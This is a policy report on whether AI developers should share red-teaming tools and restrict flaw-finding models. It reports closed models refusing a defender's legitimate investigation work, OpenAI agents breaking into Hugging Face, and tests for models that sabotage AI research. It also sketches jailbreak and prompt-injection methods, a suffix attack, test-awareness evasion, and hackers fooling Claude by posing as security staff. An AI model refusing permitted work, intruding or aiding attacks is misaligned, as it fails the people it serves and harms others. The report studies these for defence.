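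California's law, by contrast, lets developers redact details from what they publish if those details would weaken their security. It also requires them to describe how they keep unreleased model weights from being stolen. A company that wanted to keep its toolkit secret could cite the redaction provision.

The 2023 White House commitments went further than the other pledges because they covered technical collaboration as well as sharing information about attacks. The promise to collaborate was broad enough that a company could have met it by giving a rival its toolkit or just by sending someone to a meeting.

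Section 1429 of New York's law has the closest wording of any of the state laws. Under it, the state's new AI office "may consider" extra reporting or publication rules on subjects that include "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The grammar leaves it unclear whether the office could ask developers for their plans for sharing information or make them share their plans and protocols. Either way, the clause doesn't require the office to make any rules, and it covers only information. A rule based on it might make a developer publish its plan for warning other companies about a new jailbreak, but probably not the program that found the jailbreak.

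## Why do developers give away their red-teaming tools, and do they have to?

Microsoft's first public tool for attacking AI systems began as a set of scripts, each aimed at one model. The company's red team turned them into a general program called Counterfit, which Microsoft released as open source in May 2021. In its announcement, Microsoft said it had surveyed 28 organisations, including governments, small businesses and Fortune 500 companies, and that 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit came with attack methods that researchers had already published, and let security staff run them from one program that worked much like Metasploit, a popular tool for breaking into ordinary computer systems.

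Counterfit suited older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. When the team began attacking generative systems in 2022, it had to write new scripts and kept adding features as it needed them. Those scripts became PyRIT, which Microsoft released in February 2024. RAMPART, the tool for repeatable tests, followed in May 2026, together with a program called Clarity.

Clarity leads engineers through questions about a product before they write any code, rather than attacking the product. A team that wants to let several people edit a document at once, for example, has to decide whether users need to see each other typing or only need to know that nobody's work will get lost. Several AI "thinkers" then look for ways the design could fail, and the program saves the team's decisions as text files alongside the code. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees nearly always come from early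 design mistakes.

Other organisations publish tools too. The chip company NVIDIA backs garak, a scanner that probes language models for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software library for running and scoring tests of models, covering general abilities as well as attacks. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It uses an "auditor" model to put the model under test through simulated situations, and a "judge" model to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. At the launch, Anthropic reported that it had run Petri on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions and found many kinds of bad behaviour.

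| Tool | What anyone can download | Licence | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfit | A program that runs published attacks on older kinds of AI | Open source | Microsoft |
| PyRIT | A toolkit that generates attacks on generative AI and scores the replies | MIT | Microsoft, with outside contributors |
| RAMPART | A framework for repeatable tests of agents | Open source | Microsoft |
| Clarity | A program for questioning a design | Open source | Microsoft |
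| garak | A scanner for language models | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA and volunteers |
| Inspect | A library for testing models and agents | MIT | UK AISI |
| Petri | An automated auditor for models | Open source | Meridian Labs, a non-profit |

The licences for PyRIT, garak and Inspect come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them on November 9 from GitHub, the site where most of these projects keep their code. MIT and Apache 2.0 are both permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the software but provide no warranty.

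### What the owners keep

A company can publish a toolkit without publishing its best attacks. PyRIT's first release came with well-known jailbreaks from public sources, so Microsoft didn't have to reveal anything new its red team had found in its own products. As Siva Kumar explained to Help Net Security, RAMPART is mainly a harness, and each user adds adapters, connectors and datasets. That lets Microsoft publish the harness and keep the tests it has written for Copilot private.

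UK AISI also shares selectively. In June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook, which it describes as open-sourcing "parts of the research stack" behind its evaluations.

No toolkit includes everything a tester needs. Petri has an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with a product's real standing instructions and surrounding software so that the model is less likely to notice it is being tested. But someone who downloads Dish to test another company's private product usually won't have that product's instructions or software. The developer also withholds the versions of its model without safeguards, which are more useful to a tester than most software.

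### Who else uses the tools

PyRIT had about 1,500 GitHub stars in July 2024 and 4,777 in November 2026. Stars are weak evidence of use because they work like bookmarks, and people can star a project without ever running it.

Contributions are better evidence, because someone who writes code for a tool has probably tried it. PyRIT has had more than a hundred outside contributors, according to Help Net Security. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that a partnership with Stanford added two automated attacks. One searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The other tries many lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones.

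Petri is the clearest case of serious outside use. Anthropic reports that UK AISI, a government tester, made it a major part of testing whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* adds that Anthropic used it in a collaboration with OpenAI, a direct competitor.

Red Hat, a software company, publishes a tutorial and a video that teach developers to attack their models with NVIDIA's scanner, garak. NVIDIA says on the project's home page, *garak*, that many firms have built successful products on the scanner, but it doesn't name them. UK AISI says that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its related tools.

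The evidence is thinner for Microsoft's oldest and newest tools. In December 2021, Microsoft said that organisations of all sizes had "heavily downloaded and explored" Counterfit, which is mostly a claim about downloads. Siva Kumar's success story about RAMPART comes from Microsoft's own incident team. None of these examples includes a count of flaws that an outside company found with a free tool and then fixed.

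### The reasons developers give

Microsoft said in 2024 that it built PyRIT because sharing red-teaming resources across the industry "raises all boats". That assumes a company gains when its competitors become safer. Sometimes it does, since a scandal about one email assistant can put customers off all of them. But a company can also win customers by having safer products than its rivals, and sharing the tools that made them safer gives up part of that advantage.

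In 2026, Microsoft gave a more specific reason: a hidden instruction that works against one agent often works against another with small changes. This is a better reason for sharing attacks than for sharing software. If a company publishes only its red-teaming software, other companies still have to discover for themselves any new attack its red team has found.

Pete Bryan of Microsoft's red team told CSO Online that one reason for the company's open-source releases is that customers need to test their own products. That reason fits the tools much better, because the travel agency can connect RAMPART to an assistant that the model's developer has never seen.

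UK AISI has no product to sell, so its reasons are a little different. It spent two years building software to evaluate advanced models, and says that sharing it makes the same work easier for others. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) adds that letting outsiders review Inspect's code helps people trust it. This matters for a government tester because a company that gets a bad result will want to know whether the test was at fault.

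### Does any of this make sharing a duty?

No statute requires a developer to share its toolkit, so any duty to share it would have to be moral. One possible basis for that duty is that the developer created the risk. It sells a model that sometimes follows instructions in strangers' emails, and it can't remove that weakness entirely, so it should at least help customers find out how vulnerable their own products are.

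This argument is good, but it covers only the developer's own customers and the people their products affect. It gives Microsoft no reason to help a rival's customers, who can also download PyRIT. It also doesn't settle how the developer should help. The developer could keep its software private and either attack a customer's assistant itself or pay an outside firm to do it.

Another ground for a duty to share is that people who alone can prevent a harm usually have a stronger duty to prevent it than one bystander among many. Only the developer knows how its model behaves without safeguards and which flaws it has found but not repaired, so this ground supports a duty to disclose test results and known weaknesses. It gives little support to a duty to release toolkits, because others also know how to write attack software. Agent Security Index lists ten open-source tools, including one from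 the Chinese company Tencent and one from the university ETH Zurich. Counterfit packaged attacks that others had published, and PyRIT's early jailbreak templates came from a public website, with its creator's permission.

Security professionals also have a custom of sharing, though it may be much less widespread than its admirers suggest. garak's developers demonstrated the tool at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, and by then its online chat group had over 300 members, according to DEF CON's *Garak*. The American security firm Trail of Bits maintains more than 100 open-source projects. But 智东西's *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm, says its founders believed that the security industry hoards knowledge, with companies competing through secrecy while the same flaws kept coming back. They decided to solve each problem once, turn the solution into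 a tool and publish it.

Even a universal custom wouldn't create a duty by itself, but taking part in one can. PyRIT includes attack methods from many published papers, as well as jailbreak templates. A company that builds its tool from other people's free work has some reason to publish its improvements in return. This reason applies equally to users, such as a bank that uses PyRIT for years and never reports a bug.

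### Fifty firms and one tool

The remaining argument is that a toolkit is a public good. One firm can use it without leaving less for others, copying it costs almost nothing, and once the code is public, it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

In a hypothetical industry of 50 firms, each firm could spend 10 to build its own tool. Alternatively, one firm could spend 10 to build a tool and publish it, and the other 49 could each spend 1 to adopt it.

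| Arrangement | A builder pays | Each other firm pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm builds its own tool | 10 | – | 500 |
| One firm builds a tool and shares it | 10 | 1 | 59 |
| The same, and each adopter contributes work that saves the builder 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 59 |
| Two firms build and share a tool each, and all 50 use both | 11 | 2 | 118 |

Sharing cuts the total from 500 to 59. The other 49 firms save 9 each, but the firm that shares saves nothing, because it spends 10 either way. If it also spends 2 on writing instructions and answering questions, it ends up worse off than if it had kept the tool private, so each firm would like another to go first. Contributions from adopters can solve this. If each adopter does work that would have cost the builder 0.2, the builder gets back 9.8, and every firm is far better off than if each had built its own tool.

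The example assumes that all 50 firms would have built a tool, but Microsoft's survey suggests that in 2021 most organisations had nothing suitable. A free tool lets those organisations run tests they would otherwise have skipped, which may be worth much more than 9.

It also assumes that adoption is cheap. RAMPART's users have to write their own tests and connect the tool to their product, so adoption might cost 6. The total would then be 304, still well below 500.

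If a shared tool's scorer misses a certain kind of failure, all 50 firms miss it, while 50 separate tools probably wouldn't all fail in the same way. The obvious remedy is to build two shared tools, as in the last row of the table. Together they cost 118, twice as much as one but less than a quarter of the cost of 50 separate tools.

Tools also need upkeep. Counterfit was out of date for Microsoft's newest work within about a year. Of the ten open-source tools that Agent Security Index compares, three had gone more than five months without a code change. PyRIT, garak, Inspect and Promptfoo, another popular toolkit, had all changed within the previous four days.

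Still, the saving is so large that refusing to share can look wasteful, though not necessarily wrong. A spreadsheet program is also cheap to copy, and few people think Microsoft owes everyone a free one. Low cost makes a duty easier to fulfil once there is another reason for it, such as danger to people who never chose the product. By itself, low cost is a better argument for paying for the tool jointly than for obliging its developer to give it away. The 50 firms could each put 1.18 into a common fund, or a government could pay, as Britain does for Inspect.

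### Generous but optional

A critic of all these grounds could say that a developer's duty is to ship a safe product, and that publishing its red-teaming tools is generous but not required. Suppose one company keeps its attack software secret and sells an assistant that resists nearly every malicious email, while another publishes an excellent toolkit and sells an assistant that leaks its users' mail. Only the second company's customers have a serious complaint.

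This seems right about developers and their competitors. A developer may owe a competitor a warning about a flaw that affects the competitor's product, but the competitor can build its own tools or download one of the ten free ones.

The argument is weaker for customers who build on a model, because no developer can ship a model that is safe in every product. A developer that sells a model for others to build on should make sure they have a practical way to test what they build. It could publish a toolkit, run a testing service or support somebody else's software, but it does not owe customers a toolkit in particular. If good free tools already work with its model, it may have to do little more than let customers use them.

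### What the giver gains

Microsoft benefits considerably from giving away PyRIT, because the AI Red Teaming Agent it sells through Foundry runs on the toolkit. In its November 2025 announcement, Microsoft quotes a vice president at the software company Blue Yonder saying that the service helps his firm find risks before they become "costly safety incidents". When a volunteer adds an attack to PyRIT, Microsoft can offer it to paying customers. The MIT licence lets competitors do the same, so Microsoft isn't the only company that can benefit from volunteers' work.

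Hatem Ayad, a former Microsoft employee who is now chief technology officer at Clarvos, told IT Brew that Microsoft wants to become the "reference architecture for AI safety", the design that other companies copy. He also said users have to be close to Microsoft's ecosystem to use RAMPART. That may be true in practice, but Microsoft's documentation says RAMPART connects to an agent through an adapter the user writes, which should allow for agents built elsewhere. His description fits the Foundry service better, because Foundry has limits on outside agents and tools.

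A developer can gain more from setting a standard than from selling a tool. If most engineers learn to describe attacks in the terms used by Microsoft's PyRIT, products that work with PyRIT become easier to sell, and regulators looking for the "state of the art" may find Microsoft's version first.

NVIDIA may benefit in a similar way. Leon Derczynski heads garak together with the company's NeMo Guardrails team, according to his NVIDIA profile, *Leon Derczynski*. A scanner that finds weaknesses gives people a reason to install NeMo Guardrails, which restricts what a chatbot will do. NVIDIA also says that garak aims to lift the "security poverty line", the level below which an organisation can't afford to protect itself, and the company could have both motives.

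Self-interest explains why developers give away so many red-teaming tools even though no law or agreed duty requires them to. That motive also makes the supply less dependable. Microsoft, for example, has good reason to publish a tool that brings customers to Foundry, but much less reason to publish one that would mostly help people using a competitor's platform.

### A free tool with nobody to run it

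Small companies lack expertise as well as money. To use RAMPART, the travel agency would have to think of likely attacks, write them as tests in Python, build the adapter and interpret failures that happen in only some runs. If it employs no programmers, adopting RAMPART could easily cost it more than the 10 a larger firm spent building a tool.

Microsoft says that with RAMPART it deliberately reversed the usual arrangement, so that engineers write the tests, run them and treat failures like any other bug. That makes sense inside Microsoft, where an engineer who gets stuck can ask a colleague on the red team, but the agency has no such colleague. Bryan accepts that not every organisation will have a specialised red team, but he thinks any that deploys AI needs to understand its risks.

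Publishing a tool could become a way for developers to shift blame to their customers. After a hidden instruction empties the agency's mailboxes, the developer could say that the agency should have used the free tool to find the problem. That would be a fair reply if the agency had given the assistant a permission it didn't need, but a poor one if the model itself was unusually easy to fool, since the agency couldn't have fixed that. If the tool was faulty and missed the attack, an open-source licence that disclaims any warranty would not help the agency.

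A developer could avoid most of this by publishing ready-made tests for the most common uses of its model, such as an assistant connected to an ordinary mailbox. Foundry's version, which requires no coding, is a step in that direction, though it costs money and can't test everything. The developer should also remain responsible for the model's own flaws, whichever tools its customers had.

### When a developer buys the tool

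Ian Webster began Promptfoo as an open-source project on nights and weekends while he led a language model team at the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He had found that existing scanners couldn't handle problems like prompt injection. The project grew into a company that raised $23.6 million, as Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* reports.

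OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose tools it said were trusted by more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. The deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions, although some headlines that month described it as finished. By November 9, Agent Security Index listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

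So far, the promise about the open-source project seems to have been kept. Promptfoo still has an MIT licence, its latest release came out on October 25, and its code changed on the day Agent Security Index checked. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes a month, enough to try 33 different attacks about 300 times each. That limit may be older than the acquisition.

The harder problem is independence. Companies use Promptfoo to compare models, and OpenAI sells some of those models. Suppose OpenAI took a week to add a new attack that worked on a competitor's model, but three months to add one that worked on its own. Its model would look safer even though every test result was accurate. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Because the code is public, outsiders can see which attacks the tool includes, but they can't see which ones OpenAI has found and left out.

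The licence offers some protection, because anyone could copy Promptfoo's code and develop it separately if OpenAI neglected the tool or made it less fair. But somebody would have to pay for that, and the people who know the software best now work for OpenAI.

In May 2026, by contrast, Anthropic transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said it wanted the tool to stay independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as "neutral and credible". The handover doesn't remove all of Anthropic's influence, since its research programme determined what behaviour Petri first looked for, but Meridian can now change that without asking Anthropic. Anthropic's reason also counts against the Promptfoo deal, because it implies that a testing tool is less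 credible inside an AI company.

By that standard, PyRIT was never independent, because Microsoft sells Copilot and offers OpenAI's models through its cloud. Promptfoo, however, used to be independent of the large developers, and fewer such tools are left.

Other testing firms have also found buyers. Zscaler announced in November 2025 that it was buying SPLX, one of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that Agent Security Index lists. Anaconda announced a deal for Enkrypt AI in August 2026, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026, though the CrowdStrike deal hadn't closed. These buyers mainly sell security or software and don't compete to build the leading models, so the conflict of interest is smaller.

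OpenAI may make another acquisition. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that it was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits. The talks may come to nothing, and the firm mostly works on flaws in ordinary software. But if the deal went ahead, a company founded to oppose secrecy in the security business would belong to a developer that keeps its own test prompts private.

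A customer choosing between models can protect itself by using two tools with different owners. If Promptfoo ranked an OpenAI model far above a competitor's and garak didn't, the customer would have good reason to check which attacks each tool used before signing a contract.

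## Should the strongest security tools be open to everyone or only to vetted defenders?

"Security tools" can mean software for running tests, a collection of working attacks, or a model that finds and exploits flaws by itself. People who argue about openness often mean different ones.

Testing software such as PyRIT helps defenders more than attackers, because the travel agency has to repeat each attack hundreds of times, while a scammer needs only one email that works. PyRIT could help the scammer search for that email, but ten similar tools are free to download, so withholding one would slow few people down.

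A working attack spares attackers the effort of finding one themselves. Anyone can use a published jailbreak against a hosted model until the developer fixes the flaw, and after that the jailbreak is useful for testing whether the fix holds. The main question for collections of attacks is therefore when to publish them.

Models that find flaws by themselves help both attackers and defenders the most. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It found another in FFmpeg, the video program from Microsoft's case study, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also wrote exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

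Another unreleased Anthropic model combined four flaws in the Chrome browser so that opening a web page was enough to start a program on the visitor's computer. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* cautions that this result comes from Anthropic's own laboratory tests, which no one appears to have repeated independently.

| Kind of tool | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
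|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Repeated, scored tests of its own product | A faster way to try attacks, which other free tools also offer |
| Working attacks | A check on a repair, once someone has made it | A ready-made way in, until someone makes the repair |
| A model that finds and exploits flaws | New flaws in its own code, and often draft repairs | New flaws in everyone else's code |

Most of the dispute is about the last row, but Anthropic also restricts some testing software. Only qualifying customers who ask can get the programs that its partners used with Mythos.

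### The Alliance's case for openness

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which later drafted the SAFE reporting scheme, began in July 2026 with NVIDIA as its main organiser. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, lists more than 100 partners. They argue that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. If only a few companies control the best defences, a failure or policy change at one of them could leave everyone else exposed. The Alliance accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but says that keeping weights private doesn't stop a determined attacker either.

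Red Hat, an Alliance member, compares the dispute to the early doubts about Linux, the open-source operating system that many large companies now depend on. The comparison fits software better than model weights, because when someone finds a flaw in Linux, a programmer can read the code, correct it and send everyone the correction. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) also concedes that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

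Red Hat also points out that most of an AI agent is ordinary software, such as the harness that connects the model to its tools and the sandbox that confines it. This is a good argument for publishing harnesses and sandboxes, but it has little bearing on whether to publish model weights. The Linux Foundation adds that several small models in a well-designed harness have often outperformed a larger one. If so, good open harnesses will also make attackers' models more dangerous, and restricting the largest models will achieve less than Anthropic and OpenAI hope.

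### What Hugging Face says about its investigation

The Alliance's main example is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to NVIDIA, closed tools blocked essential work, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 actions "and contain the intrusion". The Linux Foundation goes further, saying Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because it had open models.

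Hugging Face confirms the first half of this claim. To investigate an attack, it had to submit real attack commands and exploit code for analysis, and the hosted models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. GLM-5.2 then helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

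But Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs, and doesn't credit the model with containing anything. Hugging Face itself closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Knowing which credentials the agents had touched must have helped with the clean-up, so the Alliance exaggerated the model's role but didn't invent it. The closed models didn't refuse all the work, either. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face's later report that they "refused a large part of that work".

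Hugging Face draws a narrower lesson than the Alliance does. It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The model it used was already public, so the case shows the value of having a good open model but doesn't settle whether the strongest models should be open too.

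### Contributions that aren't open

Some of the contributions the Alliance lists are available to everyone. NVIDIA has published NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and trace. SpaceXAI has published its coding agent, Grok Build, but only plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

Microsoft's MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness) is the only item on the list that NVIDIA describes as finding and proving exploitable flaws. Its AI agents look for possible bugs, debate whether they are real and try to prove that they are. Microsoft launched it in May as a private preview with a sign-up form (Microsoft, 2026) and widened the preview to "eligible organizations" in June. According to MeriTalk, it reached Microsoft's US government cloud in September, again as a preview for selected customers and partners. So customers still needed Microsoft's approval to use MDASH when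 the Alliance presented it in July as part of an open defence.

Many companies have joined efforts on both sides. Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA joined the Alliance after signing up as launch partners for Anthropic's restricted Mythos programme. They may want every tool they can get, which is reasonable for a defender, so their membership in the Alliance is weak evidence that they think restriction is wrong.

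### How vetted access works

The argument for Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, depends on defenders getting a head start. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, and some of them might release theirs without good safeguards. If the organisations that maintain the most important software could use Mythos first, they could fix many flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic put the head start at 6 to 12 months.

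Glasswing began with 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

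OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* explains that Blue users get GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, while Red users get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws. In OpenAI's test of complex offensive requests, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits, Sol completed 1.5% and Cyber 95%. Cyber is also less likely to refuse such requests, so the gap probably doesn't reflect skill alone.

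In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with CyberScoop's description of Daybreak.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check; decision within a target of two days |
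| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Background checks; up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight control | Organisations | Review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, testing repairs | Verified defenders | Reduced safeguards |
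| OpenAI, Red | Red teaming and penetration testing | Approved organisations | Close monitoring |

The travel agency doesn't need any of this to review its own code, because Anthropic's ordinary models will do that. It might get Defense access if someone there regularly does security work. It wouldn't qualify for Red Team access, but it could hire a testing firm that does. A small testing firm without well-known credentials must show, among other things, that it registered at least a year ago and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs separate permission to use the model for clients.

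These terms would make Hugging Face's problem easier to solve, since Defense access covers the kind of analysis that Opus and Fable refused. But a company that applied during an attack might wait two days for access, and Hugging Face did the analysis in hours. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organisations, so an investigator might have to hand over the attackers' files and the stolen passwords in them.

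Several thousand people probably have access by now, though the companies count them differently. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported "thousands of defenders" in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but one organisation may have several workspaces. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, and Anthropic gives no total for the merged programme.

Both companies also let people benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that someone who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert has little chance to steer the model towards an attack. OpenAI's security partners use its models on clients' behalf, and *Putting frontier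 cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the partners don't pass their access on to clients. Indirect access seems the most promising compromise so far, but the provider has to check who owns the code, because a criminal could submit stolen code and ask for its flaws.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

A May update, also called *Project Glasswing*, reports how many of the flaws found in Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had been confirmed and patched. Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. By the time of the update, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, some of them unchecked because the maintainers had asked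 for reports straight away. The maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530.

The totals for flaws of every severity come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic has since updated the page.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects told about flaws | 281 | 680 |
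| Flaws disclosed to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of disclosed flaws that have been patched has doubled, but the backlog has grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed more than six flaws for each one that maintainers patched. If Anthropic stopped disclosing flaws today and maintainers kept patching at the same pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog. Anthropic says it misses some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them, so the actual backlog is somewhat smaller.

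Outside checks are less favorable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings from Anthropic, of which 7,349 are public and only 217 are marked as fixed. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl may be unusual, and a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security risk, but the maintainers still had to read all 34. In June, when an even smaller share had been patched, Schneier called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

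*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figure of 217 as the result of the whole project. That can't be right, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. In October Anthropic published survey results from 33 partner organisations. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning added about 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the organisations had released over 9,300 patches.

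That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, though a single patch can fix several. Companies that fix their own code have paid engineers and don't have to persuade anyone else to act. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

A patch also does nothing until people install it. If maintainers patch 12% of the known flaws and half of all users install the patches, the head start removes only 6% of the exposure (0.12 × 0.5). If they patch 90% and 90% of users install the patches, it removes 81%. So the case for keeping a model restricted depends on how many flaws maintainers patch, and how many users install the patches, before the head start ends.

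The backlog also counts against a wide release. Defenders have thousands of flaws to fix, and any one they haven't reached yet may be enough for an attacker. Giving everyone a flaw-finding model would add reports to a queue that is already too long, while attackers could immediately use the flaws they found. Once the usual 90-day disclosure deadline passes, researchers may publish a flaw even if there is no patch.

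Publishing a flaw can help attackers exploit it before users install an available patch. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* gives Microsoft's account of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Researchers had a working exploit for one of them about a day after its disclosure. Nearly two weeks later, about 29 million internet services remained vulnerable.

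Paying for repairs would help whichever side is right. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. The credits let these groups use Claude, which can draft patches, but they don't pay maintainers for their time. CyberScoop also notes research in which models slightly behind the best failed to repair a flaw fully or added new bugs.

### What happened when people published exploits

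Security researchers were arguing about this long before language models. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publicly disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Attackers also move quickly once a flaw is disclosed. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. At first, a few skilled attackers used the flaws quietly against chosen targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

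Somebody has to disclose a flaw eventually for people to fix it, so it is more useful to compare ways of disclosing it. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers published in full immediately with flaws that they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the possible targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of periods when defenders are busy, such as the extremely busy one Glasswing has created.

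Vetting has a mixed record with older attack tools. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that professional testers use to imitate intruders. Its makers screened buyers, but criminals obtained cracked and stolen copies. Proofpoint (2021), in *Cobalt Strike*, found that attackers' use of the program rose by 161% from 2019 to 2020. In 2025 its owner, Fortra, said that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years, after a campaign of lawsuits and police action.

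These findings apply best to attack collections, because a published jailbreak spreads much like a published exploit. Open weights resemble a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike because the developer can't cut off people who misuse them, whereas the developer of a hosted model can at least close their accounts.

The older studies are less useful for judging the models themselves. They track known flaws one at a time, whereas a model like Mythos keeps finding new ones. Their patching figures also come from a period when turning a disclosed flaw into an exploit usually took a skilled person. If a model can do it within hours, even a vendor that hurries may release its patch too late.

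### Criminals and open AI tools

Criminals have already taken an interest in openly available AI attack tools. HexStrike AI is a free program that lets a language model operate more than 150 ordinary security tools. Check Point (2025) reported in *Hexstrike-AI* that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix's network equipment, and that some claimed to have succeeded. Criminals often boast, so these posts are better evidence of interest than of damage.

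A case from early 2026 is better documented. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The security firm Team Cymru then linked a server from the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source attack tool. But the attacker also relied on commercial AI services, and used AI to exploit exposed login pages and weak passwords faster and at larger scale, not to develop new exploits.

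Restricting access to a model's weights didn't prevent the best-known case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. They persuaded the model to help by posing as staff of a security firm doing defensive tests, the kind of lie identity checks are meant to stop. Most of the tools they had it run were ordinary open-source ones. Neither this report nor Amazon's measures how far the attackers would have got without AI.

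### What the sides disagree about

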